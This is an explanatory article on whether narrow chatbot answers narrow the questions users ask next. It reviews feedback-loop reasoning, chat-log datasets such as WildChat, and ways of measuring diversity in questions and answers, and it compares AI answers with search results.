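# Do narrow AI answers narrow what people ask next?

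## What would count as a feedback loop between answers and questions

A feedback loop between answers and questions is a process in which answers affect later questions and those questions affect later answers. People often use AI chatbots by asking, reading the answer and asking again, and their later questions tend to build on earlier answers. A system whose answers cover a narrow range of content might therefore narrow what people ask next, and narrower questions might bring narrower answers in turn. Researchers look for this loop in experiments and in chat logs, which are stored records of users' messages and a system's replies, in order. They compare answer diversity (how varied the content of a system's answers is) with question diversity (how varied the questions from one user, or a whole population, are).

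Suppose someone asks a chatbot why they sleep badly, and the answer covers coffee, screens and irregular bedtimes. They ask how late in the day they can drink coffee. The chatbot suggests stopping at lunchtime, and they ask whether tea counts. The chatbot compares black and green tea, and they ask which green tea has the least caffeine. Each follow-up question takes up something in the previous answer. If the first answer had also mentioned snoring, medicines and worry, the person might have asked about snoring. Or they might have asked about coffee anyway, because they drink six cups a day and already suspected it. Testing whether narrow answers narrow later questions means comparing the conversation that took place with the one that would have followed a broader answer, but nobody can observe both.

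### Two links and the loop gain

In a feedback loop, narrow answers would lead people to ask narrower questions, and those questions would lead the system to give narrower answers. Evidence for only one of these effects does not show a loop. If people base their next question on the last answer, but the system answers narrow and broad questions with the same breadth, the narrowing stops after one step. It also stops if narrow questions get narrow answers but people choose their next question without regard to what they have read.

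Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim of a feedback loop in *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*. In a sample of over 200,000 ChatGPT conversations, they found that when answer diversity was one standard deviation higher, the diversity of the user's next question was 0.50 percent higher. Their regression measures only the association between an answer and the next question, so it leaves out the link from questions back to answers. This gap is common. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) had already complained in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that studies concentrated on AI's influence on people and neglected people's influence on AI.

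The link from question to answer, at least, has an obvious mechanism. A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation so far with each new message, so the wording of one question can affect every later reply. When an assistant searches the web before it replies, the effect shows up in its search terms. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that about 80% of the terms in an assistant's first search came from the conversation history and 30% from the latest message (the two overlap), and that later searches increasingly used words from earlier results. This evidence doesn't show how much a narrower question narrows the answer.

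Size matters because a loop can exist and still do almost nothing. Suppose that narrowing the answers by one unit narrows the next question by 0.1, and that narrowing the questions by one unit narrows the next answer by 0.5. A question that is one unit narrower, for whatever reason, then makes the next answer 0.5 narrower and the question after that 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 narrower. This product is the loop gain: the share of a change in question diversity that remains after one trip round the loop. A second trip leaves 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, a third leaves 0.000125, and the whole series adds up to

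1 + 0.05 + 0.0025 + … = 1/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.05.

The loop has added about 5% to the original narrowing. A gain of 0.5 would double it, and a gain of 0.9 would multiply it by ten. At a gain of 1 each trip passes on the full change, so the effect never dies out, and above 1 it grows until the questions can get no narrower or something from outside intervenes. (Qiu and colleagues find the same threshold of 1 in a model of beliefs passing between an AI and its users.)

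The gain of the loop is the effect of answers on questions multiplied by the effect of questions on the next answers. For the first effect, Yu and colleagues report an association in which questions were 0.50 percent narrower when answers were one standard deviation narrower. An estimate of the second effect is missing. Even if the association were wholly causal, the gain would reach 1 only if questions that were 1 percent narrower made the next answers two standard deviations narrower.

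A conversation can also narrow without a loop because of topic persistence, the tendency of a conversation to stay on its subject whatever the system answers. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,155 conversations in which people privately noted why they sent each message, gives some idea of how large this effect could be. Of all user messages, 57.0% extended or deepened the previous task and 12.5% made a completely new request. Excluding opening messages, which were a quarter of the total, about three in four messages extended or deepened the previous task. A strong loop would produce this pattern, but so would people working on one problem until they were done.

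### Three timescales

The shortest loop runs within a conversation, through the text that both the user and the system can see. A slower one runs over months of use, through the user's habits and whatever the system stores about them. The slowest runs across model generations. People learn from one model, and their writing and ratings of answers help train the next, which then answers everyone. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) draws the same distinctions on the system's side, between adapting within the current context, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model's parameters (the numbers set by training).

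Each timescale has its own gain, and evidence for one does not apply to another. Opening a new chat can erase narrowing that built up over ten messages, but a user's habits remain. A model trained on narrower data affects even first-time chatbot users.

Over months of use, people can settle into a few ways of phrasing requests while the range of things they ask for keeps growing. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) covers 7,955 users and about 140,000 chat sessions, and analyzes the phrasing around a request separately from the request itself. Among long-term users, phrasing settled into two to four types per person within about five sessions, while roughly two new kinds of request appeared for every three further sessions. A study that measured only wording would have found rapid narrowing and missed this growth.

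Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, counted purposes and subject areas for about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. The range narrowed by some 10–30% between the first and last quarters of users' time on the service. In a public set of ChatGPT logs, the less active users branched out instead. Neither pattern shows whether the answers contributed, since people may find out what a tool is good for and stick to that. The paper also found that changes in the Copilot population as a whole were about three times as large as changes within individual users and came mainly from new users with different habits, so plotting question diversity over calendar time can be misleading.

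### Harmful narrowing, useful focusing, and whose variety falls

Questions should get narrower when someone is getting close to a solution. The web searches in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* narrowed from one to the next, and the results got better. People work this way too. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used language models to annotate about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations for signs of skill. It found that step-by-step refinement of a request was highly characteristic of the most skilled users and essentially absent among the least skilled. A run of closely related questions, which any diversity score will register as narrowing, is therefore also characteristic of competent use.

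Narrowing does harm when it keeps people from finding something that would have left them or others better off. The bad sleeper's questions about green tea are useful if the cause is six cups of coffee, but they distract from the cause if it is a breathing disorder. The chat log is identical in both cases, so a study cannot establish harm from a fall in question diversity alone and must also measure outcomes. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) did this in an experiment on searching for concerts and other live events. When a chat replaced the usual filters, people browsing with no fixed aim valued their final choices significantly less, while people looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well.

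Variety within one person's questions (individual diversity) can also change independently of variety across everyone's questions (collective diversity). If a chatbot gave every bad sleeper the same list of eight causes, each of them might ask about more things than they otherwise would, but collective diversity would fall because they would all ask about the same eight. Individual diversity can also fall while collective diversity does not, at least in wording. Zhu and colleagues found that each user's phrasing grew more uniform with experience, but different users' phrasing did not become more alike. Narrowing in one person's questions and narrowing across a society therefore need different measurements, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

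### Embeddings and confounding

To compare thousands of questions, researchers turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Yu and colleagues used a model that represents each text with 384 numbers. The question about black tea would land near the one about green tea and some way from one about snoring. Researchers then use one of several formulas to measure how spread out a set of questions is, and treat the result as its diversity. The method takes little compute and works at any scale. However, the distances don't measure whether a question was worth asking, and they can reflect changes in phrasing as well as changes in subject.

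The harder problem is confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both of the things whose connection is being studied. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) faced this problem in *Worth the Wait?*, which examined whether slow answers put people off. Long answers take longer to write, difficult questions draw long answers, and the strongest models are often slow, so a simple correlation between waiting and satisfaction reveals little about the effect of waiting. They instead used delays caused by congestion at the companies running the models, which were unrelated to what anyone had asked. On a French government site for comparing chatbots, each doubling of the wait for the first exchange cut the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. This matters for studies of feedback loops because they can use only conversations with a second question, so anything that makes people give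 up early also changes who is left to study.

The most likely confounder between questions and answers is the user's purpose. A programmer repairing one script asks narrow questions and gets narrow answers, so the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. A researcher cannot reliably infer that purpose from the log. One participant in the study by Jin and colleagues asked about preparing for a trip, got a standard checklist, and then asked for a structured breakdown. In the log, the second question looks like a simple response to the first answer. The participant's private notes describe an anxious, inexperienced traveller who found the checklist generic and thought it had overlooked the conference they were travelling for. When three leading AI models tried to infer such reasons from the conversation, their guesses averaged 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to what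 the person had written. Statistical controls based on the text of a log will therefore miss much of what drives the next question.

### WildChat

The main log studies use WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues at Cornell, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities gathered it by running two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and demonstrations (*WildChat*, 2024). One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their messages. The first full release holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to the end of April 2024.

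The current release, WildChat-4.8M, was still the largest public one when Chen and colleagues used it in November 2026. It runs to the end of July 2025 and adds GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model o1. The public version has 3,199,860 conversations, fewer than the name suggests, because the publishers removed toxic ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) puts the number removed at 1.54 million. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that collection is continuing, but the data don't yet cover how people question the models of 2026.

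Much of the release is of little use for finding a loop. A loop requires at least two questions, and only about 41% of conversations in the first release have that many. Conversations in the current release appear to be even shorter. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) counts 5.2 million exchanges in 3.2 million conversations, or 1.6 each, compared with 2.5 in the first release. A good part of the current release is also automated. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of conversations begin with a block of text shared by at least a hundred others. Over 200,000 come from what seems to be a bot in an online game's group chat, where, as Potts and Sudhof note, successive messages in one "conversation" probably come from different people. The bot conversations appear only from spring 2025, while a popular prompt for generating image descriptions accounts for many conversations in part of the earlier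 period and then disappears. Unless a study removes such conversations, they can raise or lower measured question diversity even when no one has changed what they ask.

WildChat's users are also unusual. Zhao and colleagues expected it to overrepresent people from the IT world and from the Reddit forums where links to the service circulated, along with some people attracted by anonymity. Hicke and Tomlinson confirmed the skew by comparing WildChat with Copilot. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, while travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%. WildChat mostly lacks casual users with everyday questions, who may be the most likely to accept an answer's framing. It also identifies people only by a scrambled IP address, so one person on two devices counts as two users, and after filtering there are about 1.4 conversations per address.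 That is enough to study steps within a conversation, but researchers can follow the questions of only a small, atypical group for months.

Other collections also have gaps. ShareChat, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses alongside WildChat, covers five chatbots up to October 2025, but it contains only conversations that users chose to share publicly, and these may differ from the ones they didn't share.

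## How to measure the variety of questions and answers

Researchers measure the variety of questions or answers either by sorting them into topics and counting, or by turning them into embeddings and measuring how far apart the embeddings are. The two approaches can give conflicting results for the same chat log, and so can two formulas within one approach.

### Counting topics

The simplest measure is the number of categories someone searched. In its live-events experiment, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* counted how many of three segments (music, sports, and arts and theatre) each participant looked at. Anyone can check this count by hand, but it is crude. Fifty different kinds of concert count as one category, and someone who looked at fifty concerts and one football match gets the same score as someone who divided their time equally between music and sports. The same count can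 also reflect very different amounts of effort, because trying another segment takes one click in a menu but a new query in a chat.

Topic entropy takes account of how common each topic is. If pᵢ is the share of questions on topic i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

It is zero when every question is on one topic and highest when all topics are equally common. Because the scale is logarithmic, the numbers are hard to interpret: eight equally common topics give 2.08 and sixteen give 2.77, so twice as many topics produce only a third more entropy. For this reason Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study of the range of claims in AI answers, used the exponential of the entropy instead:

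D = exp(H).

The effective number of topics, D = exp(H), is the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy, H. If a group's questions fall into four topics with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94 and D ≈ 2.6. If the shares change to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, H rises to about 1.33 and D to about 3.8, although a simple count still gives four topics.

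The effective number depends on the list of topics. The bad sleeper's questions about coffee, black tea and green tea count as one topic if the list has an entry for sleep, and as three if it has an entry for each drink. The formula also treats all topics as equally different, so a move from green tea to black tea counts as much as a move to tax law.

Qiu and colleagues designed lineage diversity to deal with this second problem. They extracted concepts from WildChat conversations with a language model and grouped them into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters near the root. For any two concepts u and v, the formula uses the smallest cluster that contains both. If |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |Tᵤᵥ| the number in that cluster, then

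lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of |T| / |Tᵤᵥ|) / log |T|,

where the average runs over random pairs from the collection. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, a collection in which every pair shares a cluster of 100 scores 1 − log 100 / log 10,000 = 0.5. The score is 1 if every pair meets only at the root, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

Repetition has a large effect on this score. If one concept makes up a tenth of the entries in a collection, about one random pair in a hundred consists of that concept twice and has a ratio of 10,000. If all other pairs meet only at the root, these repeats raise the average ratio from 1 to about 101 and lower the score from 1 to 0.5.

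Jaccard distance compares conversations two at a time, using the set of topics in each:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (topics in both) / (topics in either).

If one conversation covers coffee and tea and another covers tea and snoring, they share one of three topics, so their distance is 2/3. Qiu and colleagues averaged this distance over all pairs of conversations. The average measures how much conversations differ from one another, but not how broad each one is. Two conversations with no topic in common have a distance of 1 whether they cover one topic each or ten.

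### One log, two opposite trends

Suppose four users each ask about a different topic: sleep, cooking, tax and football. Each user's effective number of topics is 1, and the group's is 4. If all four divide their questions equally between sleep and cooking a few months later, each user's effective number rises to 2 while the group's falls to 2.

| | Effective topics per user | Effective topics, all users together | Average Jaccard distance between users |
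|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| After | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Individual diversity has doubled and collective diversity has halved. Ecologists, who developed most of these formulas to count species, often divide collective diversity by individual diversity. Here that ratio falls from 4 to 1, which means the four users now choose the same mix of topics.

### Distances between embeddings

Embedding measures don't need a list of topics. Researchers usually scale each embedding to length 1 and compare two of them by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For embeddings x₁, …, xₙ of length 1, the cosine is the product xᵢ·xⱼ, and the most common measure of variety is

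average pairwise distance = average over all pairs of (1 − xᵢ·xⱼ).

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) applied this formula to keywords from AI answers about climate solutions. They also tracked how often each of 48 topics came up, because an overall score can't show which solutions the answers had stopped mentioning.

Another approach measures each text's distance from the centre of its group, ‖xᵢ − c‖, where c is the average of all the group's embeddings. Yu and colleagues used this distance as the diversity score of a single question or answer, and the largest such distance as the diversity of a whole group. They took the largest-distance measure from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), who used it in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* to compare the range of topics in scientific papers with and without AI methods.

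For embeddings of length 1, the mean squared distance from the centre depends only on how long c is:

mean of ‖xᵢ − c‖² = mean of (‖xᵢ‖² − 2xᵢ·c + ‖c‖²) = 1 − 2‖c‖² + ‖c‖² = 1 − ‖c‖².

The second step holds because every ‖xᵢ‖ is 1 and the average of the xᵢ is c. Liu and Shu (2026) point out in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that ‖c‖² is also almost exactly the average cosine between pairs. Average pairwise distance and mean squared distance from the centre are therefore nearly the same number, so agreement between them does not independently confirm a result.

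The identity also explains why reported scores cluster near 1. Questions on many subjects have embeddings that point in many directions and largely cancel out, so c is short. If its length is 0.2, the mean squared distance is 0.96 and the typical distance (its square root) is 0.98, so greater variety can hardly raise the score. Suppose questions fall equally into K unrelated topics, with the embeddings of different topics at right angles. Then ‖c‖² = 1/K, and the typical distance is √(1 − 1/K). Going from 20 topics to 25 raises this distance by about 0.005, from 0.975 to 0.980, and doubling the topics from 50 to 100 raises it by about the same amount, from 0.990 to 0.995.

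A percentage change in such a score therefore has no fixed meaning. This applies to the 0.50 percent change that Yu and colleagues report, and to their comparison of the scores for ChatGPT (1.027) and Google (1.052).

Scores also depend on the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. Liu and Shu ran the same Reddit comments through three encoders, and the average cosines between random pairs were 0.111, 0.520 and 0.924. By the identity above, the typical distances from the centre would be 0.94, 0.69 and 0.28. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) examined an encoder whose centre had a length of 0.85 on English Wikipedia sentences, which implies a typical distance of 0.53.

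An encoder with a low typical distance is not necessarily bad. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three encoders whose average pairwise distances on the same sentences were about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and describe their performance on practical tasks as broadly comparable. But scores from different encoders cannot be compared with each other. Liu and Shu also advise against using a general language model that was not trained to compare sentences, the kind of encoder that gave them 0.924.

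### Unusual answers and broad answers

An answer's distance from the centre measures how unusual the answer is, not how many views or topics it contains. A more unusual answer can even contain fewer of them.

If an answer's "diversity" score is its distance from the centre of a set of answers, an answer that covers more topics can score lower. Suppose the set covers four unrelated topics equally, so that its centre is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). An answer entirely about the first topic has the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0) and is √0.75 ≈ 0.87 from the centre. An answer that gives equal space to all four topics has the embedding (½, ½, ½, ½) and is 0.5 from the centre.

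Real encoders behave much as if they averaged sentences, although they don't do exactly that. Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences into one text and compared its embedding with those of the separate sentences. The more the sentences differed from one another, the further the text's embedding was from theirs on average (rank correlation 0.88). They also proved that if each embedding in a collection is averaged with a few others chosen at random, the expected average distance between the resulting embeddings falls. The embedding of a text that mixes many subjects therefore tends to be near the common centre.

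To measure breadth within an answer, a researcher has to divide it into parts. Gao and colleagues define semantic dispersion as the average pairwise distance between an answer's sentences, with each sentence embedded separately. In the example above, with one sentence per topic, the broad answer scores 1 and the narrow answer 0.

Wright and colleagues divided answers into individual claims instead. A language model extracted the claims, a second model grouped those that implied each other, and the effective number of groups served as the diversity score. This is closer to what a reader would mean by a range of views, but it takes more computation and introduces new errors. In their checks, about 14% of claims were missing from a group they belonged in. Such a claim can count as a new idea and inflate the score.

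For the main log result, Yu and colleagues scored each answer and each question by its distance from a centre. Their regression therefore shows that more unusual answers came before slightly more unusual questions, but not that answers with more views in them came before more varied questions. Someone who asks ten questions in a row about a rare disease of parrots would get ten high diversity scores, even though all ten questions are on the same topic.

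### Sample size

The largest distance from the centre tends to grow with the number of texts, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme one. If one question in 10,000 lies beyond some threshold, a sample of 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a sample of 50,000 has a 99% chance. Hao and colleagues had many fewer papers with AI methods than without, which would have biased the comparison. So they drew 1,000 papers at random from each group, calculated the largest distance in each sample, and repeated this 1,000 times.

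Yu and colleagues don't describe such a step. They compared questions that a search engine could plausibly answer (21% of the total) with those it could not (79%), and the largest distances were 1.0421 and 1.0826 respectively. Even if both groups had exactly the same spread around a common centre, the most extreme question would come from the larger group 79% of the time. The 95th percentile of the distances is a better guide because it doesn't tend to grow with the sample. Yu and colleagues report it as 1.0329 for both groups and call the result qualitatively similar to the one for the maximum, so either one figure is a misprint or the difference between the groups disappears at the 95th percentile.

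Topic measures have a related problem, because small samples miss rare topics. Drawing equal numbers of texts helps but doesn't fully solve it. As Wright and colleagues explain, a given number of claims may capture nearly everything that a narrow source contains while missing much of a broad one, which makes the narrow source look relatively better than it is. They equalized coverage instead, meaning the estimated share of all claims that belong to groups already in the sample. With n texts, of which f₁ topics appear exactly once and f₂ exactly twice,

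coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂].

If a sample of 100 questions includes 20 topics that appear once and 10 that appear twice, its coverage is about 0.80. A second sample of 100 questions, with 5 topics of each kind, would have a coverage of 0.95. To compare the two, a researcher would discard questions at random from the second sample until its coverage also fell to 0.80, then calculate the effective numbers.

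### Length, language and templates

Message length can shift an embedding score even when the content stays the same. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 long Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The average pairwise distance fell from 0.55 at 10 words to 0.39 at 150 under one widely used sentence encoder, but barely changed under another.

Changes in the length of texts can look like changes in their variety. An earlier study by Liu found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, relative to the previous trend, while liberals' comments changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, the difference between the groups was still 81% as large. On two technical question-and-answer sites, where answers had grown longer after ChatGPT's release, the same method showed an apparent loss of variety, but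 length fully explained it. Liu and Shu also looked at 12 studies that compared time periods and could not confirm that any had adjusted its similarity scores for length.

The same error can affect chat logs. A follow-up such as "does tea count?" can be much shorter than the message that opened the conversation, so length alone could create or hide a trend from one question to the next. Long answers are also a problem because the encoder that Yu and colleagues used cuts off text after 256 word pieces (words or fragments of words) by default, according to documentation quoted by luciancap001 in the forum post *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. In the longer English WildChat conversations that *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) analyzed, ChatGPT's replies averaged 1,008 words. At the default setting, the embedding of a reply that long would reflect at most its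 first quarter.

Researchers sometimes subtract the centre from every embedding and rescale the results to length 1, but this common correction can make measurements of variety less accurate. Liu and Shu tried it on stories from a well-known experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which writers who saw an AI's idea produced stories more similar to each other. After the correction, the AI-assisted stories appeared less similar under all three encoders, because they lay closer to the centre and rescaling magnified the small differences between them. Comparing texts of similar length is safer than applying this correction.

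Embeddings can group texts by language as well as by meaning. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) tested this with translations of 1,500 sentences into eight languages, using embeddings from models not specially trained for the purpose. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence with a different meaning was closer to the original than the translation was. Zhao and colleagues found that 53% of exchanges in the first WildChat release were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. A change in this mix of languages could change measured diversity even if people kept asking the same things.

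Templated prompts, which people or programs send repeatedly with small changes, can dominate parts of a log. More than half of about 15,000 WildChat interactions labelled as German start with the same request for ten keywords, according to *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024). If the template made up exactly half and the other questions were spread equally over 20 other topics, the effective number of topics would be 8.9 with the template and 20 without it. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations from their main analyses because each shared its first 75 characters with more than 75 others.

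Shared news can also lower collective diversity for a while. Liu and Shu studied 30 US political events and found that comments in different Reddit threads became more alike in the week of an event and the week after. The effect was gone by the sixth week. People were discussing the same subject, but comments within a single thread did not become more alike.

### Choosing and checking a measure

A researcher who wants to measure narrowing, or to judge someone else's measurement, could proceed as follows.

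1. Decide whether the claim concerns one answer, one person's questions or everyone's questions. Use the effective number of topics for people and populations, and calculate it at both levels. For breadth within an answer, use claims or separate sentences. Call distance from the centre "unusualness".
2. Remove templated and automated messages, analyze each language separately, and read a sample of what remains to check the labels.
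3. Equalize coverage for topic measures and sample size for embedding measures. If a result rests on a largest distance, repeat it with the average and the 95th percentile.
4. For embeddings, state the encoder, its cut-off and the average cosine between random pairs, so that readers can tell how much room the score has to move.
5. Compare texts within narrow bands of length. Then replace each text with a random one of the same length and rerun the analysis. Whatever effect survives the replacement is due to length.
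6. Repeat the analysis with a second encoder and with a topic measure, and list the topics that gained or lost the most. If the measures disagree about the direction of change, report them all and read the texts to find out why.
7. Run the whole analysis on artificial data in which nothing changes. When Liu and Shu did this, a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so in 10–15% of runs.

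## Are AI answers narrower than the alternatives?

The feedback loop can start only if AI answers are narrow, and whether they are depends on what the person would have consulted instead. The bad sleeper could have opened a page of search results, asked a doctor or gone to a library. A chatbot's answer might be narrower than the search results and broader than the doctor's answer. Most studies compare AI answers with search results. Others compare AI answers with one another, and one compares them with what ordinary people say.

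Breadth matters only when a question has several good answers. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* gives the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl and a store's closing time as examples where everyone wants the same answer. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked five AI search systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. Four systems got them all right. The fifth, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its ordinary results), gave Atlanta as the capital of Georgia, so the only variety in the answers was a mistake. The researchers also asked questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither" and repeated them five minutes later. Up to 27% of the answers changed. A diversity score would count those changes as breadth, although someone who asked once would see only one answer.

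### Compared with search results

Yu and colleagues compared answers to real WildChat questions with Google. To find questions that a search engine could plausibly answer, they trained a classifier on 3,000 questions, using labels that a language model assigned and people checked. Across 234,839 conversations, the classifier marked 21% of questions as searchable, requiring an estimated likelihood of at least 90%. In a check of 100 pairs, each with one question marked searchable and one marked non-searchable, it was right 91% of the time. If errors were equally common in both groups, the true searchable share would be about 26%.

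The non-searchable questions appeared to be more varied, but the gap between the two groups' largest distances is weak evidence of this because their printed 95th-percentile scores are identical. The difference in topics is stronger evidence. Searchable questions leaned towards only four of 24 topics: looking up specific information, travel, advice and calculations. Non-searchable questions included requests for images, fiction, role-play and editing. Chatbots may therefore widen the range of things people ask a computer for, even if their answers are narrow. Confirming this would require search logs from the same period, which Yu and colleagues did not have.

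For the searchable questions, Google's top five results scored 1.052 and ChatGPT's answers 1.027. On creative topics, ChatGPT scored higher, at 1.190 to Google's 1.114. Each score is the largest distance in a pool of texts, so it can't show whether one answer contains fewer ideas than one page of results. Comparing five results with one answer also gives Google more chances to include an extreme text. Yu and colleagues report similar results when they use only Google's top result, and when they use the 95th percentile instead of the maximum. These checks would largely answer this objection, but the paper gives no figures for them. At most, the comparison supports a claim about search results as a pool, for the one-fifth of questions that a search engine could handle.

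Wright and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they counted claims. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, using 200 different prompts per topic, and collected the top 40 Google results for each. The effective number of claims in the search pages averaged 3,110 per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the broadest model. The real gap is probably larger, because the sample of search claims was less complete than the models' samples.

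But hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways. This comparison concerns what a whole population could come across, and the difference may be small or absent for a single reader. Kirsten and colleagues counted the concepts each system covered for the day's 100 top trending searches. Coverage averaged 72% for a version of GPT-4o that always searched the web, 67% for Google's ordinary results and 66% for Gemini. It averaged only 51% for a version of GPT-4o that could search but didn't have to, and whose answers often lacked recent information.

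Search results also made the models' answers broader in the claim study. The models averaged an effective 940 claims per topic without search results and about 1,600 when given passages from web pages. The search pages had about 3,110, so retrieval closed about 30% of the gap. Part of the remaining gap comes from the study's design, because the models had access to only the top 20 results while the search baseline used 40.

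### The same question, asked many times

Even a broad answer can reduce collective diversity if everyone gets the same one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions from WildChat, 50 times per question, and compared the embeddings of the answers. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. Different models' answers were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Switching to another chatbot would therefore add less variety than one might expect.

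Jiang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.1–0.2 for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs respond to different questions. Two answers to the same question will be more similar just because they share a subject, so the figure of 0.8 should be compared with a higher baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) estimates one using answers from 43 of the original study's models. It pairs answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of answer pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the baseline rate, so some sameness remains after accounting for the shared subject.

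The re-evaluation also found a different pattern in the original study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors from the 43 models, 90.2% of answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. One dominant idea with many rare ones is arguably narrower than two groups. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so it is a poor guide to the others.

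Real users word their prompts differently, which can change the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors in five other ways, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but a change of that size could be due to chance. All five rewordings asked for something creative or unusual, which the bad sleeper is unlikely to do. The claim study is more relevant to ordinary use because its 200 prompts varied naturally, and its answers were still less varied than search results.

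Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor the re-evaluation establishes how similar people's own answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online participants but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) instead compared models with existing records of what people say when asked to name members of a category. The study gave 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies, and oak accounted for 95% of the trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. The test doesn't use embeddings, so the dispute over similarity thresholds doesn't affect it. However, it compares models with ordinary people making trivial choices, so it provides little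 evidence about how a chatbot's explanation of insomnia compares with a doctor's.

The two studies that followed models over time had conflicting results on whether answers are getting narrower. Parikh found that newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional one-word answers, while the latest generation of Claude models gave less conventional ones. Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims in every family except Qwen. These findings can both be right, because a model that almost always answers "oak" when asked to name a tree can still make more varied claims about oaks than its predecessor did.

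Peter and colleagues tested which ideas go missing by asking models for the best climate solution in 64 different wordings. They compared eight model families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made models mention renewable energy far more often, and socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large post-trained models as for smaller models that had not been post-trained. An increase that large would take a topic from 10% of answers to 83%. In a similar test on poverty and homelessness, mentions of universal basic income rose and mentions of landlord reform fell.

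The baseline in this study is a raw model, which few people would consult about climate policy. Comparing answers with that baseline shows which ideas training pushes out, but a page of search results might omit those ideas too. Many of the prompts also asked for one sentence on the "best" or "most promising" solution, which encourages picking a favourite.

### The sources that AI search cites

AI search could add breadth by consulting pages that people would never reach on their own. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search services with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. AI answers cited 4.3 pages on average, while a first page of ordinary results listed 10.3. But the AI services spread their citations more evenly across websites, and 37% of websites appeared only in AI search.

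Zhang and colleagues in one place describe this 37% as a share of the websites that AI search cited, but their breakdown suggests that it is a share of all the websites found, with another 38% found by both kinds of search and 25% only by ordinary search. If so, 37 of every 75 websites cited by AI search, or about half, were absent from the ordinary results. Six services would probably find more websites than two even if they all worked the same way, and Copilot alone supplied nearly half of the AI citations. Someone who uses one AI service sees fewer sources than on a search page, but people who use different services may together see more.

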